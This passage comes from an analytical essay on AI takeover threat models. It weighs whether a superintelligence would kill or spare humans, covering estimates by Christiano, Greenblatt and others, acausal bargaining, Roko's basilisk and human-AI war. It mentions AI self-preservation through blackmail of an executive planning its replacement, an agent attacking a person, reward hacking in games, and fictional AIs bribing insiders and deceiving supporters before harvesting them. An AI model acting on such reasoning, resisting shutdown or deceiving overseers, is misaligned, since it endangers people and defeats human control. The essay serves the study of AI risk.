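Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, had already answered a version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up by leaving a hole for Earth in a Dyson sphere. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and orbits 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun. Its disc therefore covers (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) of a sphere at that distance, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard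 Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky notes that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. Similarly, an AI would need some reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if it gave up very little by doing so.

How much sunlight the AI would give up also depends on the engineering, because the hole would have to follow Earth around the Sun. If the AI left a permanent gap along the whole orbit instead of moving its collectors, it would lose about 0.004% of the Sun's output, nearly 100,000 times as much as with a moving hole. Keeping people alive without natural sunlight could take less energy than letting sunlight through to Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take more.

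Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would be content with a few solar panels. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he expects training for this to produce AIs that keep looking for ways to do slightly better. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that when several AIs hold power, rapid expansion will happen even if only some of them want it, unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

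Kornetzke also suggests that a superintelligence obsessed with knowledge might see the biosphere as the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. That would give it a reason to preserve the biosphere. But the AI might be satisfied with recording the genomes and keeping some samples, in which case it would have no use for eight billion living people.

### When a tiny preference decides

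In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at roughly 50%, but thought Soares had explained badly why it was so high. Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guesses that the delay from keeping Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year.

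The longer the AI delays, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the universe is expanding. But this loss happens over billions of years, and a month is only about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

Sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference would settle the matter. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive could do so, but if it slightly preferred them dead, the small amount needed to spare them wouldn't change its mind. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

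None of this refutes Soares's conditional claim, since a wholly indifferent AI would lack even a tiny preference for sparing people. But Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of mass death than three others, of which he considers war between powerful AIs the most likely. Expanding a few days faster makes almost no difference to AI society overall, but it might win one AI a much larger share of the resources, so an AI at war might lose too much by delaying at all for people's sake.

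He also worries that weaker AIs might make threats during a takeover and carry them out, or have no reliable way to stop people from interfering except by killing them. The remaining cause is an AI whose preferences conflict with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a delay, or simply dislike people.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. This would remove the cause of death that Christiano considers most likely, but it would also mean the AI gives up little by sparing people. Soares's expectation that everyone will die therefore depends even more on the AI not caring about people in the right way.

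Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with Christiano and objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky presented the danger. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared a false prediction of near-certain death to a climate activist's claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone and said he had only set out to explain what an indifferent AI would do.

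### What it would mean to care a little

Training could give an AI a small preference for sparing people. Christiano argues that a mind's preferences are usually messy, and that there are many ways for it to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we can observe, and they care a little about weaker creatures even when they gain nothing from it. This single example is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to be less confident that an AI would not care at all.

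Another commenter suggests that an AI influenced by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It might not want to create humans if none existed, but still avoid harming the ones already here.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI can have some human values without giving humans a share of the future. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences.

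Suppose an AI has a slight preference, among millions of others, for "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares list ways this could still go badly, without predicting any of them. The AI might grant any wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. It might also digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies alone in a simulation, where the first to master the environment could become a permanent dictator.

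Christiano has replied that helping people without ruining their lives is easier than this suggests. Someone who wants to help another creature will usually try something else if it hates the help on offer. An AI with slight but ordinary kindness could ask people whether they wanted it to edit them. Soares answered that people might approve each small change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But he said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them, rather than kill them.

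Part of this disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares says he would not count people as survivors if the AI replaced them with an "optimized" imitation of humanity. Greenblatt likewise counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He would call it extinction if an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it. But he would count people confined to a shelter as alive, even if they had lost the oceans and everything else outside.

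### Would a superintelligence be moral?

A superintelligence might also spare people because it had worked out that killing them is wrong. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee this, but some philosophers think intelligence and morality are harder to separate. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines their arguments.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if a superintelligence exceeds humans at every kind of reasoning, it should also exceed them at moral reasoning. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it should realise that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to moral features of the world may be linked to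 learning to respond to other features. If so, removing an AI's moral abilities might make it worse at solving problems.

Dung replies that both arguments are about ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about motives. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about following them. It could reconsider its goal of making paperclips, but it would have the same reason to keep that goal as Bostrom's grain-counting AI has to keep its own. People often revise their goals, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like the human need for oxygen, which people don't lose by reasoning about it.

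Bostrom considered the objection that a superintelligence would discover objective moral truths and be motivated to act on them, and the mathematician Olle Häggström develops a version of it. The objection depends on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

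Dung argues that these views provide no protection even if both are true. Internalists know that some people can discuss morality expertly without feeling any motivation to act on it, but they say these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Even if internalism is true, someone could still build such a machine.

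Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. Dung sees this as another way a superintelligence could act badly. But if sparing people would take only a billionth of its resources, a weak moral motive might be enough, unless the AI had a strong reason to kill them. The more serious problem is that the AI might have no moral motive.

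A moral superintelligence might not favour people alive now, either. Greenblatt raises the possibility that future AIs will see no special moral importance in existing humans. An AI that cared equally about everyone who could ever exist might prefer to use Earth's resources for a larger number of happier beings.

Dung also points out that developers can train an AI to excel at pursuing almost any reward, even one as trivial as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their developers intended. Dung admits that his point about training may not hold for systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He also assumes that the reward determines the system's goal, which Turner disputes.

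Shulman considered the same question more than a decade before his exchange with Soares. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, discuss three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful, keep a benevolent disposition as it grew more capable, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. Shulman could think this and still agree with Christiano, because an AI doesn't have to be benevolent to leave people a billionth of its resources.

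### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if somebody else offered it something in return. For example, it might one day meet aliens who wanted humans to survive. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he would still say that the AI had killed those people.

Some researchers think parties the AI will never meet could even reward it for sparing people. In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts the other will reciprocate.

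*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns this idea into a concrete proposal. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through space, it would run many realistic simulations of societies about to build superintelligence. An AI that takes over a simulated world would get ten real planets from the humans outside if it commits itself to leaving people free on Earth before it is intelligent enough to detect the simulation. Otherwise, it would get at most a computer to run on.

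An AI that has just taken over the real world cannot be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. For an AI that wants as many planets as possible, sparing Earth is therefore worthwhile if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects that an AI that mainly wants to survive would be even easier to persuade.

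Matolcsi reports that Soares doubts enough civilisations would succeed to trade for people's survival. If success required 75 more lucky events, each with even odds, humanity would succeed in only about one in 4 × 10²² possible continuations of history. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, they could barely buy a single star for the humans who failed. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider how often civilisations like ours succeed from a much earlier starting point, such as 200 years ago.

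Soares also thinks successful humans would have better uses for the planets. Matolcsi says he would contribute from his own share, and that only a few people would have to do the same. He concedes that his scheme is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximise total happiness, because it gives up several planets in one world to save one planet in another.

The scheme also requires the AI to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation before it has harmed anyone. Greenblatt thinks AIs may well spare people for reasons like this, but called it "totally insane to depend on this".

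### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these considerations in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all people. He starts with deaths from rapid industrial expansion. He guesses that there is an 85% chance that the AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody would pay them. He estimates around a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough to prevent these deaths. This leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AIs would have a small motive and that it would be enough.

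A small motive to spare people could fail to protect them. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and AIs in an industrial race might be unable to slow down without losing. An AI might also never get round to helping, just as people and organisations rarely do well at easy tasks that hardly matter to them.

Greenblatt lowers the risk slightly because he allows a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive to spare people, enough to use more than a thousandth of its resources on it, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He then adds the deaths that an AI might cause on purpose.

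| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industry has not already caused extinction |

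The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Takeover itself contributes much more to the expected number of deaths than to the risk of extinction. An AI could kill a great many people to win a conflict and then have no reason to pursue the survivors. Failed takeover attempts could also kill people.

Every input is a guess. The most important is the 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which Greenblatt ran out of time to defend in detail. One reader put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, most of it from future dealings with aliens. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with complete power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them all. So on the reader's figure, AIs with complete power would cause extinction at least 85% of the time, even if the two agreed about everything else.

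Greenblatt has also lowered his estimate. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he originally put the chance of literal extinction at about one in three, but he later edited the comment to give a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die. He thinks moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't affect what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived it.

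### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive, in zoo-like conditions, leaving 8% for outcomes in between.

Levin doubts that people would passively let industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise sharply. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep many patients alive until they have more patients than they can treat.

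He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. The comparison is weaker for humanity because people are spread across the planet and don't all go through the same impact at once. Wars and plagues have often killed a large part of a population and left the rest alive.

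Levin calculates that about 89% of people would die in expectation in a takeover, far more than Greenblatt's 50%. But the two figures may not describe the same event. Levin's 63%, 29% and 8% cover every outcome of superintelligence, including those with no takeover. He does not show how he derives 89% from them, but the figure fits if a takeover means any outcome in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of humanity dies on average in the intermediate cases (the 8%): (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%.

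This calculation leaves out takeovers in which almost nobody dies, but Greenblatt includes them. If such takeovers made up ten of Levin's 63 percentage points, his expected death toll would fall to about 70% (33 ÷ 47). Some of their apparent disagreement may therefore come from defining takeover differently.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI that wanted everyone dead might not be able to kill them all. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team looked for ways an AI could cause extinction. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, starting from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for any such method to conclusively wipe them out.

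They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

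The team therefore could not rule out extinction. But it found that to cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

Soares could accept all of this and still expect an indifferent AI to kill everyone. Vermeer's team studied an AI trying to destroy humanity with weapons, diseases and gases while people could still stop it. Soares is describing an AI that already controls the world and builds on a scale that changes the Sun's light or Earth's temperature. It could cause extinction without aiming to, and people's large numbers and wide dispersal would not help them if the whole planet froze. Vermeer's findings are more relevant to the takeover itself, when an AI would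 have to work with technology closer to today's. They make it more likely that a violent takeover would leave survivors, although the survivors would still need protection from whatever the AI built afterwards.

People have some protection before that point because AI depends on them. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that people supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity much as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, factories, power stations and shipping. They expected this automation to take a long time because robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI, and they thought each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

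As Hinton's remark about power stations implies, this protection would end once machines could do the work. Until then, it would cover only as many people as the AI needed, and the AI could choose which ones.

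## Could an AI tell bad actors from the rest of humanity, and would it matter?

An AI that could choose which people to keep could also choose which people to harm. This might seem reassuring, because a superintelligence could work out who had abused AI systems or tried to destroy them, and it might have no quarrel with anybody else. If so, a takeover would endanger a few guilty people and Hinton would be wrong that everyone is in the same boat. The argument needs four premises:

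1. A superintelligence could identify the people who had wronged or threatened it.
2. It could act against those people alone.
3. Being so selective would cost it little.
4. Its reason for harming people would depend on what they had done.

The first three premises become more plausible as AI becomes more capable, because they are about ability. The fourth is about motive, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence does not make it more likely to be true.

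### Identifying the wrongdoers

People leave detailed records of what they do, especially at work, and AI systems can already use them. The agent MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh's background before publishing its attack on him. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model learned from company emails which executive planned to replace it. A superintelligence with access to far more records could probably reconstruct who ordered a shutdown and who carried it out.

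Sorting the whole human population is harder than finding one culprit. Suppose that a million of the world's eight billion people have wronged the AI, and that it classifies 99.9% of people correctly. It would catch 999,000 wrongdoers but also accuse about eight million innocent people, so almost nine in ten of the people it accused would be innocent. It could make fewer mistakes by investigating each suspect more closely, but whether it did would depend on how much it minded harming innocent people.

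An AI's judgement may also be worse than its intelligence suggests. Mythos 5 used clearly invalid arguments to conclude that a real programmer was simulated, and the conclusion always suited its task. An AI that wanted to punish somebody might reason similarly about guilt. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that when current AI defies humans, it has usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. He expects a significant share of rogue superintelligences to be similarly irrational. In his example, a physics experiment upsets an AI's understanding of the world so badly that it tries to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. Levin's generalisation doesn't fit every case, since Mythos 5 reasoned badly but pursued its task steadily. Still, an AI in the state he describes would judge guilt poorly.

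Even a perfect record of the past would not show who will threaten the AI next, because someone who has never thought about opposing it could decide to do so tomorrow. The first premise treats wronging the AI and threatening it as similarly detectable, but a future threat may not leave evidence the way a past wrong does.

### Harming them alone

Human armies kill bystanders partly because their weapons are imprecise and their information is poor. A superintelligence might lock one person out of every computer system, or send a small drone after them, without harming anyone else.

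But an AI is most likely to have such precise control after it has taken over, and much of the killing could happen before then. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover otherwise. If there were many rogue AIs, it would also be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death, for example through a pandemic.

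In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans, which they present as possibilities, not forecasts. One scenario shows how an attempt to be selective could go wrong. A robotics company at war with governments secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine. It releases the pathogen everywhere, intending to protect its own employees and use the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

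Humans make the decisions in this scenario, but an AI could face the same choice of weapons. The company selected people to save, not people to kill. When a weapon spreads by itself, protecting a short list of people is much easier than killing only the people on such a list, and most innocent people would not be on the protected list. Critch and Tsimerman count such a disaster as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only some of the victims.

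A precise attack could also make enemies of people who had been harmless. If an AI disabled one engineer, the engineer's colleagues, relatives and government might resist it. But people who believed the AI would leave them alone might not fight. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Being selective might then benefit the AI overall, but only until it no longer needed those allies.

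### Could the survivors build a rival?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason why an AI might not stop at the people who had opposed it. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. Humans alone might have no chance against the first AI, but a second superintelligence could be a real problem for it. The first AI would therefore want to stop anyone from building one.

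A superintelligent AI could watch everybody to stop them from creating a serious rival, but people would try to evade the surveillance, and a single success might be enough. Soares thinks that taking people apart for materials would be much easier. This reasoning applies to every group of survivors that could eventually rebuild the necessary industry, regardless of what they had done, including people who had welcomed the AI.

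Carl Shulman replied that an advanced AI society could easily police everyone, because even several superintelligent police per human would use few resources compared with keeping that human's body alive. The police could also run the humans' habitat, which he compares to a retirement home. They would need no special technology, because the AI society would already be using equally secure AI and robots everywhere else. Christiano similarly said that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the risk of serious trouble from humans tiny using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

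A rough calculation supports Shulman, at least once the AI has expanded into space. If policing people took as much power as their bodies use, the total would be 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output but nearly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. An AI that had only just taken over might find that a heavy burden, and this is also when it would have the most reason to fear a rival.

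A superintelligent AI might not need to watch everyone, though. Building a rival with present methods takes advanced chips and large data centres, which are much harder to hide than an idea. An AI that controlled the chip factories could ignore most people for a long time. Its most dangerous rivals might be built by other AI systems, which would be better than humans at designing a superintelligence.

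Soares could still say that a wholly indifferent AI wouldn't use even a tiny amount of its resources to guard people. Shulman's reply does show that an AI with some small reason to keep people alive need not kill everyone to deal with the risk of a rival. But it gives little support to the hope that an AI would sort the guilty from the innocent. The police Shulman describes would guard the kindest person on Earth as closely as the most dangerous, and people would survive because the AI had made them harmless.

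### When conduct matters

An AI that wants retribution or deterrence has reason to care what people have done, or at least what it thinks they have done. Human writing also contains a great deal about justice, including the idea that punishing an innocent person is wrong. If AI systems trained on that writing learn vengefulness from it, they might learn this restriction too.

Even an AI with no sense of justice might in effect treat people according to their conduct. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, partly because groups with conflicting aims, and different species, have often coexisted without catastrophe. If that is right, the people most at risk might be the few who went out of their way to fight the AI.

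This is a good defence of the fourth premise only if the AI's activities don't harm the people it ignores. Many animals have lost their habitats to people who paid them no attention. If an AI's factories poisoned a river, the people downstream would suffer whether they had supported the AI, opposed it or never heard of it.

An AI that is removing threats would use a person's past conduct only to predict what they might do next. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit of value by disabling someone and would lose 1,000 if a rival succeeded. Disabling a person is then worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that they will help build a successful rival. The AI might put the chance at 10% for an engineer who has already tried to sabotage it, 1% for an engineer who has always been friendly, and one in a million for someone with no technical skills. It would disable both engineers, even though it considers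 the friendly one ten times less likely to help build a rival.

If disabling a person took 50 units instead, the threshold would rise to 5% and the friendly engineer would be safe. So a good record protects people from this kind of AI only if it brings them below the threshold. As the AI grows more powerful, disabling people may take fewer units, which would lower the threshold. But people's chances of building a rival may also fall, which would make everyone safer, including the saboteur.

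The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. If that premise is true, innocent people are safer than guilty ones even if the AI sometimes misjudges people or harms bystanders. But the AI could satisfy the other three premises perfectly and still have no use for information about who is guilty if the fourth is false.

### Would a judging AI blame the whole species?

If the fourth premise is true and an AI does want to punish wrongdoers, most people would be safe only if it judged people individually, by a standard that most of them meet.

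Philosophers disagree about how far guilt extends beyond the person who commits a wrong. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. An AI that agreed with him and objected to the abuse of AI systems would punish only the abusers. Christopher Kutz argued in 2000 that people are accountable for a wrong they knowingly take part in, even if their contribution makes no difference. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, which involved so many airmen that the city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part. By that standard, an AI might also blame a company's investors, its office staff and perhaps its paying customers.

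Many more people benefit from a wrong without taking part in it. If AI systems suffered while doing useful work, almost anyone who bought cheaper goods as a result would have benefited. The philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who benefit from an injustice can owe something to its victims. But owing compensation is different from deserving punishment, and someone who could not have avoided the benefit has done nothing wrong. An AI that treated people as guilty because they had benefited would be making a mistake that human philosophers know how to avoid, but a vengeful AI might not care about avoiding it.

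People sometimes condemn the whole species. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, small groups use AI to try to kill everybody, some of them as justice for genocide, oppression or damage to the environment. An AI that learned about guilt from human writing could learn this attitude too, and would then have something close to group-specific spite. Greenblatt thinks an AI could develop preferences about humans in particular because humans feature so heavily in its training. He thinks these preferences probably wouldn't lead it to kill people, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably come to care about something less specific than the state of the humans who happen to be alive.

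The AI might also punish people for wrongs they had done to someone else. People do this too in some laboratory experiments, although Macé and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well such results carry over to ordinary life. An AI that took the side of farm animals could find most adults complicit because they eat meat, even those who had treated every machine and every other human well.

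People who warn about indifference usually use our own treatment of animals as the example. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), published by the animal rights group Rise for Animals, reports an interview in which Soares imagined AI taking the resources people need and telling them it was "nothing personal". One of the interviewers said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison to keep others from moving in. She doesn't hate ants, but she is acting on what they might do, so the poison also kills ants that have never been in her kitchen.

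People can often separate dangerous animals from harmless ones, but how carefully they do so depends on how much they value the harmless ones. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the authorities usually have the entire flock killed, including birds that aren't infected. They could test and isolate each bird, but people don't value a chicken enough to pay for that. When a tiger kills someone, wildlife officials often try to find that particular tiger because they want the others to live.

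Rise for Animals argues that AI will inherit the idea that greater intelligence entitles one species to use another, and warns that AI might farm people. This is possible, but the group offers no experiment to support it. Human writing also contains many objections to cruelty, and nobody knows which attitudes a superintelligence would keep.

An AI could also reach a conclusion that was bad for everyone without blaming anyone. *Moral Extension Risk* raises the possibility that a superintelligence would not set out to slaughter humanity, but would see little reason to devote much to protecting us if the same resources could go to beings it considered more valuable, perhaps aliens or other AI systems. Such an AI could judge each person's moral record accurately and still decide that the differences between people didn't matter very much.

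### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of an AI that punishes selectively is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a blog founded by Yudkowsky. He imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wished people had created it sooner. It might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this would donate more, making the AI more likely to be created.

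According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered his argument, since they could better predict what it would do. Just reading about the idea was therefore supposed to be dangerous, and it was named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko himself presented the idea as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

Roko's AI can pick out individuals precisely, but that doesn't protect decent people, because its standard for choosing whom to punish is terrible. It would spare a murderer who had never heard of AI and torture someone who understood the danger and gave away half their income.

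Most people who discussed the post on LessWrong rejected it. They objected that once the AI exists, it has no reason to carry out the punishment. Torturing people would use up resources and could not make them donate more in the past. Punishing one thief can discourage others, but punishment can't encourage anyone to help create an AI that already exists.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection as a first answer but explained in 2014 why it does not settle the matter. The objection assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. That theory has a strange consequence when someone plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves. Suppose each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the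 copy does, so players who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1 each. But the copies are bound to make the same choice, and if they took this into account, they would cooperate and get $10 each.

Yudkowsky and others have proposed decision theories that let the copies cooperate by treating their choices as linked, even though neither choice causes the other. Roko applied the same idea to a threat. In a simple example, Alice is certain that an AI called Bob will be built, and she knows his exact program. Bob will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. His threat can influence Alice before he exists because she can work out what he will do. If Bob treats his choice as linked to her prediction, he may have a reason to carry out the threat.

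The problem is that Alice needs to know a great deal about Bob. He would most like her to believe the threat and give in, without his having to carry it out on anyone who refused. Unless she can tell whether he is sincere or bluffing, her decision doesn't depend on whether he follows through, so he gains nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He also thought that a well-designed agent would ignore such threats but still accept trades that benefit both sides, so a blackmailer would have no reason to threaten it.

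Many people know about the basilisk because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. Outsiders concluded that he and his readers believed the argument. He later said he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but worried that some variant might work, and that he considered it irresponsible to publish an idea that was supposed to harm its readers.

An AI could still punish people for what they did before it existed. It might value their suffering for its own sake, or it might punish former opponents to frighten people who could still resist. The second reason would disappear once nobody could resist, so a superintelligence with complete control and no desire for revenge would have little reason to punish anyone.

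### Four people

A developer who mistreats AI systems, perhaps by amusing himself with tasks that seem to distress them, is the person the argument from discrimination expects an AI to punish. A vengeful AI might well do so if it cared about the systems he mistreated, even if it wasn't one of them. An AI worried about rivals would be more interested in his skills, and would have about as much reason to disable a colleague with the same training who had always treated the systems kindly. If the AI needed someone who understood its hardware, it might keep the cruel developer and have no use for a kind person who lacked that knowledge.

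An AI that set out to punish "bad actors" might also punish the people who did most to protect everyone else. For example, an official might order a shutdown to stop a system that was hurting people. She would have acted well by human standards, but the AI could still see her as a wrongdoer.

An AI concerned only with stopping its shutdown would not need to judge the official who ordered it. Killing her would achieve little if her deputy could give the same order the next morning. The AI would do better to disable the switch or take control of the office, and could then ignore them both. If it instead decided to remove everyone who might hold the office, the deputy would be in as much danger as the official, despite having ordered nothing.

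A farmer who has never used AI is innocent by almost any standard and poses no threat, but that doesn't protect him in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of unintentional extinction. Robots gradually take over the economy and then politics, until humans are a small minority of both consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to humans rises in some places because it doesn't affect machines. Nobody wants to kill humanity, but most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects.

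The farmer could fight for his land, but in the scenario machines kill violent protesters, treating them as pests. He would have become a threat only because the AI had already taken what he needed to live. An AI that then looked at his conduct would find that he had attacked it, and a record of who struck first might show the same. Whether the AI counted the loss of his farm as a wrong would depend on its values.

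The fourth person helps the AI take over and hopes for a reward. Critch and Tsimerman describe such people in another scenario, in which a social media AI seeks more abilities so that people can't shut it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of a company that has built a more general AI, and the robot also makes him slightly afraid for his safety. The employee hands over a copy of the company's system. The two AIs then take over the internet and many of the world's robots, and announce that they are in charge.

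In one scenario, between a few percent and half of humanity accept the AIs as a new government. A world war follows, which kills a large part of humanity and which the AIs' supporters win. At first, the AIs give the survivors pleasant and entertaining lives, and many people fall in love with AI companions whose purpose is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the AIs secretly build enough robots to run an economy without humans. The survivors don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate. Once the AIs no longer need people, they harvest the biosphere, including their human supporters, for fuel and building materials.

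This story isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is, but it shows why helping an AI provides only temporary protection if the AI values people only for their usefulness. The supporters also helped defeat the only people who might have forced the AIs to keep their side of the bargain. Soares makes the same point about trade, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with a person once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it doesn't have to pay.

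An AI could treat its supporters better than this. It might value loyalty for its own sake, just as a retributive AI values punishment, or it might want other AIs to see that it keeps its promises. But helping it would not always count in a person's favour. An AI looking for threats might notice that the employee had betrayed his previous employer for money, and conclude that he could do it again. And if the AI cared slightly about human survival in general, the employee would probably live, but so would the farmer, who had not helped it.

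## Could humans and AI systems fight although neither hates the other?

The human supporters in Critch and Tsimerman's story had no way to make the AIs keep their side of the bargain. Two sides that foresee this problem may never reach a bargain, and may go to war even though neither hates the other and both would be better off at peace. Political scientists have long studied how this happens between states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their work to humans and AI.

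He considers AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than a person has to bargain with ants. His analysis is therefore most relevant to the period before superintelligence, when either side could still lose a war.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

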